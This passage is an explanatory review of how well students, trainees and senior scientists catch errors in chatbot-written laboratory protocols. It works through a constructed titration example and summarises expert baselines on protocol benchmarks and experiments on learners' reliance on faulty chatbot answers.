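# Who can catch errors in AI-generated laboratory protocols: students, trainees and senior scientists

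## What it takes to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol

A laboratory protocol is a written, step-by-step procedure for an experiment, including its materials, quantities, conditions and precautions. Researchers and students have long taken protocols from published papers, teaching manuals, suppliers and colleagues. Many now also ask chatbots, which are programs built on large language models. These users range from first-year undergraduates to heads of research groups, and each has to decide whether a procedure is sound before committing reagents, samples or a week's work to it. So far, researchers have mostly used indirect methods to study how well people make that decision and how much training it takes.

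Mistakes in a protocol are hard to find partly because a single line contains so much. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) broke each step into an action, the objects it applies to, and its parameters, such as temperature or concentration. The order of the actions also matters, and their scoring system gives no credit for sequence if the actions are out of order, however closely the wording resembles the correct version. They report that the models of the time often produced steps in the wrong order, redundant operations, factual inconsistencies and invented actions. *PRISM* (2026) tested five models from 2025 on two biological procedures and found both missing and extra actions, although the prompts had already fixed the experimental parameters, the reagents and the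 layout of the sample plate. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often they make them now.

Such faults do not spoil the prose, and readers are used to taking good prose as a sign of care. It is now a less reliable sign. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed large collections of preprints and peer reviews, not protocols, and found that the use of language models had reversed the usual link between complex writing and the quality of a paper. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge, from a model's explanation, how likely its answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve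 accuracy. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and a specialist should have more to go on than tone and length. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) found that advice raised people's confidence under every rhetorical pattern tested, including patterns that did not improve accuracy.

### A constructed example

The following procedure is an invented example that no chatbot wrote and no study used. Suppose a student wants to make 250 mL of 0.10 M hydrochloric acid from a 12 M stock (M means moles per litre). The student will then use the acid to measure the concentration of an ammonia solution by titration, adding the acid gradually until a dye changes colour. The student receives six steps.

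1. Wearing goggles and gloves, in a fume hood, measure 20.8 mL of 12 M hydrochloric acid into a 250 mL volumetric flask.
2. Add distilled water to the acid up to the mark, stopper the flask and mix. This gives 0.10 M acid.
3. Fill a clean burette with the diluted acid.
4. Pipette 50 mL of the ammonia solution into a conical flask and add two drops of phenolphthalein.
5. Add acid from the burette, swirling, until the colour changes, and record the volume.
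6. Calculate the ammonia concentration from that volume and the concentration of the acid.

The procedure has four flaws, and each calls on different knowledge.

A reader can check the volume of stock with arithmetic alone. Dilution does not change the amount of acid, so 250 mL of 0.10 M solution needs 0.10 × 250 ÷ 12, or 2.08 mL, of the 12 M stock. Using 20.8 mL would make the solution about 1.0 M, ten times too strong. The stock concentration is correct, and a reader can confirm it in the University of Illinois safety guide to mineral acids, which lists concentrated hydrochloric acid as about 38%, or 12 M.

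Someone with safety training can spot the wrong order of mixing in step 2. Senese explains in *Why is acid always added to water, and not the reverse?* that water poured onto acid first forms a very concentrated solution, which can release enough heat to boil and splash. Acid poured into water starts out dilute and releases too little heat to do this. A safety newsletter from George Washington University (2024) applies the same rule to hydrochloric acid. If nothing splashes out, the finished solution is the same in either case, so the student's results would not reveal the mistake.

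The protocol omits a step between steps 2 and 3, standardising the diluted acid. The concentration of commercial concentrated acid is not known accurately, according to the chemistry teaching site AUS-e-TUTE, so even a perfect dilution gives only an approximate figure. Analysts therefore standardise the diluted acid by titrating it against a precisely weighed amount of another substance. Truman State University's *General Standardization Procedures for Strong Acids and Bases* uses dried sodium carbonate, in samples of 0.20 to 0.25 g. This check would also have caught the misplaced decimal point. Samples of that size use up roughly 38 to 47 mL of 0.10 M acid but only about 4 to 5 mL of 1.0 M acid, a difference that most people would question.

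Recognising that phenolphthalein is the wrong dye takes some acid–base theory. A titration reaches its equivalence point when the acid added exactly matches the ammonia present, and its end point when the chemist sees the dye change colour. For the two to agree, the dye's whole colour range must lie within the steep part of the pH curve, according to LibreTexts' *Acid–Base Titrations*. Phenolphthalein changes between pH 10.0 and 8.3. For 50 mL of 0.1 M ammonia and 0.1 M hydrochloric acid, the science-video publisher JoVE puts the equivalence point at pH 5.28, within the range of another dye, methyl red (4.2 to 6.3). The standard buffer equation, pH = pKa + log([NH₃]/[NH₄⁺]), gives the size of the error, using a pKa of about 9.25 for the ammonium ion. Even with acid of the intended strength, the pink would begin to fade after about 8 mL and be gone by about 45 mL, but the reaction needs 50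 mL.

Phenolphthalein is a plausible mistake because it is the right indicator for a similar experiment. In a teaching manual hosted by eCampusOntario, half the laboratory sections use acetic acid, sodium hydroxide and phenolphthalein, and the other half use ammonia, acid and methyl red. A student who remembers the first combination may be reassured because step 4 looks familiar.

### Noticing, locating, explaining, correcting

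"Finding the mistake" can mean any of four things. A reader may notice that something is wrong with the titration, locate the error in step 4, explain that the colour will change too early, or correct the step by writing "methyl red". People can do some of these without the others. A technician who has always used methyl red for ammonia could correct the line without being able to explain the correction. A student might sense that 20.8 mL is a lot of acid without knowing how much to use instead. The missing standardisation leaves no faulty line to point to, so a reader must already know what a complete procedure contains to notice the gap.

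AI models can score very differently on identifying an error in a protocol and on repairing it. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) altered validated biology protocols by replacing a parameter or reagent, deleting a critical step, making two distant steps inconsistent, or making an instruction too vague to follow. Each protocol had one type of alteration, which had to be plausible in context. Each model then had to name the type of error and repair the protocol. When a step had been deleted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the error type in 78.4% of cases, but its repairs scored only 38.9 out of 100. For replaced parameters and reagents, the figures were 79.4% and 61.2. The two scales differ, since a partly correct repair gets half marks, and the results may not apply to chemists. Still, a study that scored only identification would have made the model look much better at handling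 deleted steps than one that scored only repairs.

What a test measures also depends on its format. As Li and colleagues note, LAB-Bench, an earlier set of biology questions for AI models, tests protocol troubleshooting through multiple choice. Whoever answers such a question doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, and one of the options is the correction.

Researchers often count successes using planted errors, which are mistakes they put into a text on purpose. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reader flags, and a false alarm is a correct step that the reader flags as wrong. Someone who queried the 20.8 mL and the phenolphthalein, and objected to the burette, would have a detection rate of two in four and one false alarm. A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a reader who marked all six steps as wrong would catch three of the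 four flaws. That reader would also raise three false alarms and miss the absent standardisation.

Training in one method, and not only ignorance, can lead someone to flag a correct protocol as wrong. A University of Idaho manual has students determine the strength of hydrochloric acid with sodium hydroxide that they have standardised themselves, without using sodium carbonate. Someone trained only on the Truman State method might take the absence of sodium carbonate for an error.

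### Relying on a machine's answer

A reader who has the skill to find an error may still not look for it. Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting machine output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and describes two ways to fall short of this, over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A chemist who discards every chatbot protocol unread avoids the bad ones, but relies on the chatbot no more appropriately than a student who follows them all.

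Many experiments measure reliance by asking for an answer twice, before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes. If people start out right and the advice is wrong, keeping their answer is correct self-reliance and giving it up is over-reliance. If they start out wrong and the advice is right, changing their answer is correct AI reliance and refusing to change it is incorrect self-reliance. This design fits protocols poorly. People generally ask a chatbot for a procedure because they do not have one, so they have no first answer to keep or change.

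Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, takes two forms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which credits Mosier and colleagues with the distinction, calls them commission errors and omission errors. A student who measures out 20.8 mL because the chatbot gave that wrong figure makes a commission error. A student who knows what standardisation is, but does not think of it because the procedure left it out, makes an omission error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they held more favourable views of AI. Establishing whether a protocol is missing a step may take an afternoon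 in the library, whereas redoing a dilution sum takes a few seconds.

People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gives separate measures for how much advice influences a decision and how aware the person is of that influence. Surveys that ask students how much they depend on chatbots measure only their awareness.

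### Who the readers are

Studies describe their participants in many ways, but most participants fit into three groups. Novices have little or no laboratory experience. Trainees are students or junior researchers, from undergraduates who have taken some practical courses to doctoral students. Specialists hold a doctorate or have equivalent experience in the technique concerned. A senior scientist is therefore a specialist in some techniques and close to a novice in others. For example, a neuroscience professor who last used a burette at nineteen could well miss an error involving the indicator phenolphthalein that a second-year chemistry student who had just done the practical would catch.

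Years of experience are thus a rough stand-in for knowledge of the technique. Experienced people do gain some general habits, such as checking quantities, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing the work and that written instructions seldom state. The Truman State procedure, for example, has the analyst titrate until the solution "just begins to turn from blue to green", and an analyst learns how green that is by overshooting a few times. But experience in one technique may supply little of the tacit knowledge that another requires, and studies do not always record which kind of experience their experts have. The five reviewers who audited Li and colleagues' altered protocols held doctorates and had roughly three to five years in biological laboratories. The specialists who corrected a separate set of real protocols for the same paper had a reported average h-index of 27,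 a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's publications. Neither description shows whether a reviewer had ever performed the procedure under review.

Knowledge of AI is different from knowledge of the subject. Bengio and colleagues define AI literacy roughly as the ability to use AI tools effectively and to one's benefit. Someone who has it may know that a confident tone is not evidence and that chatbots leave steps out. Both are good reasons to check all six lines more carefully, but AI literacy does not include knowing the pH at which phenolphthalein changes colour. Research does not always separate the two kinds of knowledge. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies of novices among their 22, and put the other two in a single category for people with expertise in the domain or in AI.

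### What kinds of study exist

The most direct study would give novices, trainees and specialists protocols written by a current model, with the model's own errors left in, and record which errors each reader noticed, located, explained and corrected before starting lab work. Few studies come close to this design, and most cover only part of it.

| Kind of study | What participants work with | How close it comes |
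|---|---|---|
| Expert baselines: human scores on tests also given to AI models | Protocols with planted errors, or questions about protocols | Trained readers and the right kind of text, but researchers chose the errors |
| Experiments with wrong chatbot advice | Mostly short answers to questions or problems | Measures deference to a machine, often without laboratory content |
| Observations and surveys in teaching laboratories | Whatever the chatbot produces during a real course | The right setting, but usually without a full count of missed errors |
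| Trials of beginners working from AI advice | Model output that they act on | Shows what happens in practice, but success or failure may not reveal which errors they noticed |
| Studies of doctors and teachers | AI diagnoses, assessments and similar advice | Can compare levels of experience, but the knowledge involved is different |
| Tests of models alone | Protocols with planted or natural errors | Shows which errors are hard to repair, with no human reader |

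Planted errors are limited to mistakes that somebody thought of. Li and colleagues reduced this limitation by adding 259 errors that occurred naturally in protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, though people wrote those protocols too. Their four types of planted error also don't clearly include pouring water onto acid, where every ingredient is correct and only the order is wrong.

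Tests also change how people read. Participants asked to find mistakes know there are probably some to find, and each protocol in Li and colleagues' planted set contains exactly one. The student with the hydrochloric acid procedure has no such information and might reasonably think the checking was done after correcting the 20.8 mL.

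## How well trained scientists find mistakes

Much of the evidence on trained scientists' ability to find errors in protocols comes from tests of AI models. Developers want to know whether a model could help someone do difficult laboratory work, including work with dangerous pathogens, and they need experts' scores on the same test to interpret the model's. These scores, called expert baselines, often get only a sentence or two in a long document about the model. Baselines for finding protocol errors range from below 40% to almost 80%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the tests work.

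### Three tests, four scores

The highest baseline comes from ProtocolQA, the protocol part of the LAB-Bench question set. For each question, the writers put a serious error into a common published protocol, described the result of the experiment and asked how to fix the procedure. Doctoral-level scientists chose the right fix about 79% of the time. Test-takers could use any tools they had except AI chat programs, so they could search the web or open a textbook (Rodriques, 2024, *LAB-Bench*).

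OpenAI later made 108 of the questions harder by removing the answer options, so test takers had to write a short answer. It did this for its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a safety document on two of its models. OpenAI gave this version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and their median score was 42%.

Lucky guesses alone cannot explain a drop of 37 points. If a scientist knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 79% therefore corresponds to knowing 72% of the answers with four options, or 58% with two, which is still well above 42%. The options probably also helped because a reader can check whether each proposed fix would have prevented the result, and may recognise the right one without being able to think of it unaided. Rodriques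 acknowledges a similar weakness when models take such tests, since they can rule out unlikely options without knowing how to work out the answer. Some of the drop may have other causes, since different people took the two versions and OpenAI does not state how long its scientists had or whether they could look things up.

Multiple-choice tests can still be hard. OpenAI reports an average human score of 40% on 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

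For TroubleshootingBench, a test in the same model card, OpenAI wanted protocols that nobody could find online. It asked scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out procedures they had used themselves, and to change several steps significantly if a procedure came from a publication. They then wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols. Each question introduced a subtle or realistic error, such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample, and described the failed result. Twelve other scientists with doctorates answered the questions in their own words. OpenAI reports an 80th-percentile score of 36.4%, so roughly nine of the twelve scored lower. The median cannot have been higher than 36.4%, so comparing that figure with the median of 42% on ProtocolQA makes the two tests look closer in difficulty than they were.

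BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, is more like proofreading. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it covers 11 laboratory techniques and has no answer options. Each protocol contains one mistake that would make the experiment fail, which the reader has to find among other, harmless changes. The human "experts" scored about 38%. Ivanov says they were graduate students because the budget was too small for anyone more senior, and doubts that they are comparable with the scientists in LAB-Bench.

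| Test | What readers know beforehand | How they answer | Time and tools | Who they were | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | The experiment failed, and how | Choose an option | Any tools except AI chat; time unclear | Doctoral-level scientists | About 79% |
| ProtocolQA without options | The experiment failed, and how | Own words | Not stated | 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory work | Median 42% |
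| TroubleshootingBench | The experiment failed, and how | Own words | Not stated | 12 scientists with doctorates | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| BioLP-bench | One change will make the experiment fail | Own words | Unclear | Graduate students | About 38% |

Having a doctorate explains little of this range, since people with doctorates produced both the highest and the lowest scores. The graduate students scored near the bottom, but on a test that no group of senior scientists is known to have taken. Training may still matter a good deal, but measuring its effect would require giving both groups the same questions. Until someone does, the expert scores of 38% and 79% are mainly evidence about the two tests. This limits what can be concluded when beginners with AI help beat an expert baseline, as some have.

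Familiarity with the protocol probably matters more. A scientist may remember the correct version of a common published protocol, or find it in a few minutes and compare the two line by line. That comparison isn't possible with TroubleshootingBench. Its errors are also subtler than the ProtocolQA errors, which OpenAI calls "egregious". OpenAI doesn't state whether it matched people to protocols from their own field, and a virologist may not specialize in protein engineering.

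Low motivation, on the other hand, could have lowered the scores. Rodriques reports that human participants often did not think LAB-Bench's long DNA-cloning problems were worth the time, so the baseline for those problems may understate what trained molecular biologists can do. A scientist about to commit a month's worth of samples to a protocol has more reason to read carefully than someone answering the fortieth question in a set.

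Scores from two 2024 models also suggest that ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench measure different abilities. Ivanov has pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 48% and 53%. On BioLP-bench they scored 7.1% and 17%. People might show a similar pattern, with some good at choosing a remedy and others at finding the faulty line, but nobody appears to have given both tests to the same scientists.

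### Before and after the experiment fails

In ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the reader knows that the experiment has gone wrong and how. Someone checking a chatbot's protocol before starting work doesn't have that information.

Suppose the only flaw in the ammonia titration described earlier is the phenolphthalein, and a student reports that the pink faded gradually over more than 30 mL instead of vanishing within a drop or two. A chemist would then suspect the indicator rather than the goggles, the burette or the dilution sum, and might identify the problem without reading the rest of the procedure. Before the experiment, the same chemist would have to check that every line was right and that nothing was missing.

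People diagnosing a failure can also stop looking, at least for the moment, once they find a cause that fits the result. They have no such signal to stop when they check a protocol in advance.

Some errors leave no failed result to diagnose. Pouring water onto the acid is one example, unless the acid splashes. Skipping the standardisation is another, because the titration still gives a believable concentration. A test whose questions start from a failed experiment would not easily include either mistake, but a reader checking a chatbot's protocol needs to catch both.

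BioLP-bench omits the description of the failure but still tells readers that there is one fatal mistake. Its harmless changes help identify readers who object to anything unfamiliar. But every protocol in all three tests contains an error, so the scores do not show how often a trained reader would reject a sound protocol.

Finding a flaw in advance should be harder than explaining a known failure, given the same skill and effort. The 42% on ProtocolQA is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate what those scientists would have caught in the same protocols without a warning. It could still be too low for a specialist reading a protocol for a technique they use every week.

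### Knowledge of laboratory safety

Catching an error such as water poured onto acid takes safety knowledge, and the human baseline for that knowledge comes from students and early-career researchers. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models on laboratory hazards and gave a sample of the multiple-choice questions to 50 people: 15 undergraduates, 33 graduate students and 2 postdoctoral researchers. They had had safety training, but on average they answered only 65.52% correctly, and the best of them reached 83%. The paper does not break down the scores by level of training, and with only two postdoctoral researchers, a breakdown could not have shown much about senior scientists.

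Each person answered 25 questions on biology, chemistry, physics or general laboratory safety. They worked from memory because the researchers barred outside resources to stop them asking a chatbot. Each set took only about 5 to 15 minutes, or 12 to 36 seconds a question. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts with reference works could have come close to full marks, and that more senior scientists would probably have done better from memory too. Both claims are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

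They also take the scores' standard deviation of 10.27 percentage points as a sign that people differ considerably in what they know about safety, but luck could account for most of that spread. If all 50 people had the same 65.5% chance of getting any question right, their scores on 25 questions would still have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, the square root of 0.655 × 0.345 ÷ 25. A test this short can give a fair average for a group, but it is poor at identifying which students could safely check a protocol.

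The questions also include a description of the hazard. One is about what to do first after a large spill of dry ice in an enclosed laboratory, and the answer is to leave and let the gas disperse. A student can know that rule, or know to add acid to water and not the reverse, and still miss a step in a procedure that breaks it.

The models in the study are now out of date. GPT-4o did best on the text-only questions, scoring 86.55%. No model reached 70% when it had to list the hazards in a described scene without answer choices.

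Zhou and colleagues also cite a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame. More than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details. More than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5, which the paper describes as moderate to high trust. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so as many as 70% rated their trust below it. The survey predates the current generation of models, and both figures may well have changed.

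### Specialists reading a model's own errors

Most errors in these tests were planted, and specialists may not think to look for the kinds a model makes by itself.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, watched ten scientists read real model answers to questions about scientific papers. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about protocols, but the readers were very well qualified. The researchers recruited them through NASA's Langley Research Center, and they had between 10 and 45 years of research experience and had written the papers themselves.

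Each scientist chose three of their papers and wrote 12 questions about them. Software searched the papers for relevant passages and passed these to a language model, which wrote the answers. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, was small and old by 2026 standards, so the number of errors it made doesn't show how many current chatbots would make. In two-hour sessions, the scientists read the answers for the first time and thought aloud. They first commented freely, then worked through a checklist of 34 questions, which the researchers had based on errors found in an earlier stage of the study.

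When reading without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper. Eight noticed wrong details in broadly correct answers, and eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false authors, dates or page numbers, and only by chance, because the error involved the scientist's own name. With the checklist, eight found invented citation details according to the results table, although the text names only five.

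For most other kinds of error, no more than three scientists reported anything new at the checklist stage. The large gain was on an error that takes almost no expertise to confirm, since anybody can look up a page number, but these scientists had not thought to do it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists were short of time and unfamiliar with this kind of language model error. Their experience had not made them suspicious enough to check, and wrong AI advice can also mislead experienced doctors and teachers.

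A checklist for protocols might work in a similar way. It could prompt the reader to redo each dilution calculation, confirm that every cited kit exists, and check whether anything needs calibrating. It would help less with choosing an indicator, because a reader prompted to check the choice would still need to know the chemistry.

The checklist may not account for all the extra errors the scientists found. Every scientist used it second, and no comparison group simply reread the answers, so a second look may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also had no complete count of the errors in the answers, so they could report how many scientists noticed each kind of error at least once, but not a detection rate. The scientists found the checklist's 34 questions tiring, which could discourage people from using it every week.

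Li and colleagues found a comparable result for machines. They gave their protocol-repair system a store of lessons from earlier mistakes and tested it on naturally occurring errors in protocols by iGEM teams. Its accuracy at naming the type of error rose from 54.4% to 76.8%, but its repair score rose only from 45.8 to 55.5 out of 100. The two measures use different scales, but the lessons seem to have helped the system more with recognising errors than with correcting them.

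The earlier stage of the NASA study gives some idea of what subject knowledge adds. Scientists on the research team commented on 68 answers about their own papers, and a specialist in language models reviewed the same answers. Of the 49 different labels they came up with for what they saw, 20 were shared, 15 came only from the scientists, and 14 came only from the specialist. One answer described how a set of microphones was tested before its first proper use. The specialist noted that detail was missing, while the scientist could name the main test that was missing and saw that the sequence of tests was wrong as a result.

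Another answer, about how the team had characterised the microphones, correctly listed four kinds of measurement but omitted the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration, the equipment, and the test conditions. The scientists thought the description would be misleading without these details. This is probably the study's closest parallel to a faulty protocol, which may contain only correct steps but omit a number needed to carry them out.

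The scientists also found answers that were true but beside the point. One asked how diffractive optics, components that shape light by diffraction, are made. The model described their properties and uses instead. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." Using phenolphthalein in the ammonia titration is a similar mistake.

The readers caught several of these errors only because they knew the papers so well. One scientist worried that people who had not read a paper closely could not tell that the model had ignored an important section. Someone who asks a chatbot for an unfamiliar technique is in much the same position.

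### Whether expert graders agree

Every score in this section depends on someone's decision about what counts as an error and what counts as a fix. There is little direct evidence on how much specialists agree when they grade protocols written by a model.

Li and colleagues had two AI models grade all the repairs in their study and human experts score 30% of the responses to check those grades. This check can show whether AI graders are a reasonable substitute for people, but not whether two specialists working separately would give the same repair the same mark.

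On ProtocolQA without options, OpenAI reports a median expert score of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%. On a separate multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% and the consensus was 80%. OpenAI does not define "consensus", but it presumably means an answer that combines the views of several experts. Since the consensus scores are higher, the experts must have missed different errors, which is a good argument for having a second person read a protocol, preferably someone with a different background.

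Specialists who agree on the facts may still apply different standards. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that some of the scientists in their study wanted full technical detail, while others called the same amount wordy. Some liked responses that acknowledged gaps in the model's knowledge, while others found them frustrating.

The same could easily happen with protocols. Li and colleagues give "Add an appropriate amount of buffer" as an example of a planted ambiguity. A specialist who has done the step a hundred times might not object to it, but a first-year student could not follow it. Models also repaired vague instructions worse than any other type of planted error, and Claude Opus 5 scored only 25.3 out of 100 on them. Part of the reason may be that several amounts would be reasonable and the reference protocol contains only one, although the graders were supposed to accept differences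 in wording.

Removing such disputes makes a test fairer. Zhou and colleagues had at least two experts check that each multiple-choice question had a single correct answer, and OpenAI put its TroubleshootingBench questions through independent expert review. The resulting tests contain fewer of the points on which competent scientists differ, such as whether to standardise hydrochloric acid with sodium carbonate or with sodium hydroxide. A specialist reading an ordinary protocol has to decide whether an unfamiliar choice is a mistake or just another laboratory's habit, and scores on filtered questions are weak evidence of how well specialists do that.

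### How well models revise protocols

Scientists could also ask a model to check or rewrite a protocol. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks covering 96 protocols. They built the tasks from the differences between published protocols and the versions that scientists using Benchling, a life sciences software platform, had adapted to their own experiments. About a quarter of the tasks were mainly audits of a plan, and about a fifth were troubleshooting. At least two scientists with doctorates and three or more years of professional experience reviewed each task.

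In results published in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. These scores do not measure how many of the revised protocols would have worked. An AI model did the marking, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult tasks. No human scientists took the test, so the results do not show whether a specialist would have scored higher.

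The researchers also calculated how Claude Opus 5 would score if someone always picked the best of its ten attempts at each task. It would still have missed about a quarter of the marks. Even that result assumes a user who can reliably identify the best answer, and who would therefore already be a good judge of protocols.

According to Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, the models' weaker answers tended to sound sensible but miss how experiments behave. Some accepted a measurement without considering calibration, an oversight much like leaving out the standardisation in the titration. Others treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it was not, or missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Human readers also struggled with technique. The errors in TroubleshootingBench were largely of that kind, and most of the 12 scientists with doctorates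 scored below 36.4%.

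## Experiments on whether students notice chatbot errors

Students who ask a chatbot for a protocol usually know less about the technique than the scientists in those tests, and they have no warning that the text contains a mistake. Several experiments have tested how students handle wrong answers from a chatbot, mostly in statistics, physics and short reasoning problems. None used laboratory protocols, so they are better evidence of how students check a chatbot's answers than of how many laboratory errors students would catch.

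### Learning statistics from a faulty chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, came closest to testing everyday use (this Li is not the one whose group tested AI models on repairing protocols). Li and Song's group built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and planted factual errors relevant to each learner's topic in its replies. Stevens News, from Li's university, describes the set-up in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they wished. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage people to use the button.

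On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% right on the same problems. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not fully randomize who was in each group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the groups would have to be very different to produce a gap of at least 30 points without the errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability, and some learners presumably blamed themselves for the chatbot's mistakes.

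Learners who did not press the button may still have noticed something. They may have been unsure, assumed that they had misread the reply, or checked the textbook instead. The 15% is therefore a minimum for noticing, and the practice scores give a rough maximum. If learners who noticed an error did as well as the group without errors, and those who missed it got every affected problem wrong, then even the most generous pairing of the published figures, 30% against 60%, would mean that only half had noticed. If those who missed the error still got 15% of the problems right, the midpoints of the two ranges imply that about a quarter noticed.

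This estimate would be too low if many learners sensed that a reply was wrong but could not work out the right answer. In a laboratory, though, noticing an error helps little unless the reader acts on it.

### Checking only what looks wrong

Some learners checked a chatbot's reply only when it conflicted with what they already believed. This saves time and works for someone who knows the subject. It fails when a beginner has no view on the matter, because no conflict prompts a check. It also fails when the reply repeats a mistaken belief the beginner already holds, because the agreement reassures them.

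*Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites a study by Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) of mistakes in AI feedback on computing exercises. Feedback that marked a student's wrong answer as correct was particularly harmful because students found these errors harder to detect.

In the ammonia titration, students could overlook the wrong indicator in this way because it looks familiar, and the missing standardisation because they are inexperienced. This strategy also works only on lines where a student already has an opinion, so someone with an opinion on three lines out of ten can't catch errors in the other seven, however carefully they follow up the conflicts.

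Some learners accepted the chatbot's replies because they thought it knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often.

Learners with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Practice scores, however, fell more among women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics. Counting only the reports would therefore have missed some of the people whose scores fell most.

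Li suggests that instructors might introduce such a chatbot only after students have learned the basics of a concept. This advice would be awkward to apply to protocols, since people often ask for one because the technique is new to them.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners 12 mathematics problems and randomly assigned them to receive AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong learned more than those who had none. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder as a result. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no learning advantage over the group without feedback. A typical faulty protocol is mostly correct, so it gives the reader even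 less reason for suspicion than feedback that is wrong half the time.

### When someone asks for a verdict

Students do much better when a researcher asks them directly whether an answer is correct. For *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026), Deutsch and Oca gave 38 engineering students four physics questions, each with an answer and a short explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. Two of the answers were wrong, and GPT-5.1 had produced both errors itself. The researchers had put each question to the model 100 times and chosen two for which it usually gave the same wrong answer.

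Thirty-six of the 38 students rejected the wrong answer on mechanics, and 34 rejected the wrong one on electricity and magnetism, a combined detection rate of 92%. They also rejected correct answers 16 times out of 76, or 21%. (One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison, but the counts are clear.) At the same rates, someone reading a 20-step protocol with one faulty step would probably catch it, but would also object to about four correct steps. Judging a physics answer is a different task from judging a laboratory step, so this example only illustrates how quickly false alarms add up when most of a text is correct.

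Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Most said they were highly confident whether or not their judgement was correct, including several who accepted a wrong answer.

Students who used AI more frequently tended to judge fewer answers correctly (rank correlation −0.364, on a scale from −1 to 1). Those more confident of spotting AI errors also tended to do worse, although that result could more easily be due to chance. Deutsch and Oca describe both patterns as lower accuracy at detecting errors. However, the score covered all four judgements. Because 16 of the group's 22 mistakes were rejections of correct answers, some frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting.

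The questions probably explain much of the 92% figure. They came from standard tests of basic concepts, and every participant had taken or was taking a relevant course, so many could have worked out the answer and compared it with the model's. The statistics learners, by contrast, were studying the material as they went along and did not have to give a yes-or-no judgement on each reply.

Students can also distrust a chatbot too much when they choose how to use it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports a field study of students who could consult ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. In 46 attempts (14.6% of the total), students ignored correct advice and answered wrongly. They less often reached a wrong answer by following wrong advice, and the study concludes that they did not over-rely on AI. That comparison depends partly on how often ChatGPT was wrong, because students could follow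 wrong advice only when ChatGPT gave it.

An older experiment shows how much students' judgment of chatbot answers depends on their familiarity with the topic. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, gave 102 first- and second-year physics students three questions with four answers each. For each question, ChatGPT had written three faulty answers and the researchers had written a correct one, but all four were labelled as ChatGPT's. Before seeing the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have earned on the question in an exam.

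Most students had seen the first question, on rolling motion, as an exercise a few weeks earlier. Students rated the correct answer 4.03 out of 5 on average for scientific accuracy and the faulty ones about 2.1, a figure inferred from the overall averages. On this question and the next, about waves, students who expected to score well rated the correct answer further above the others.

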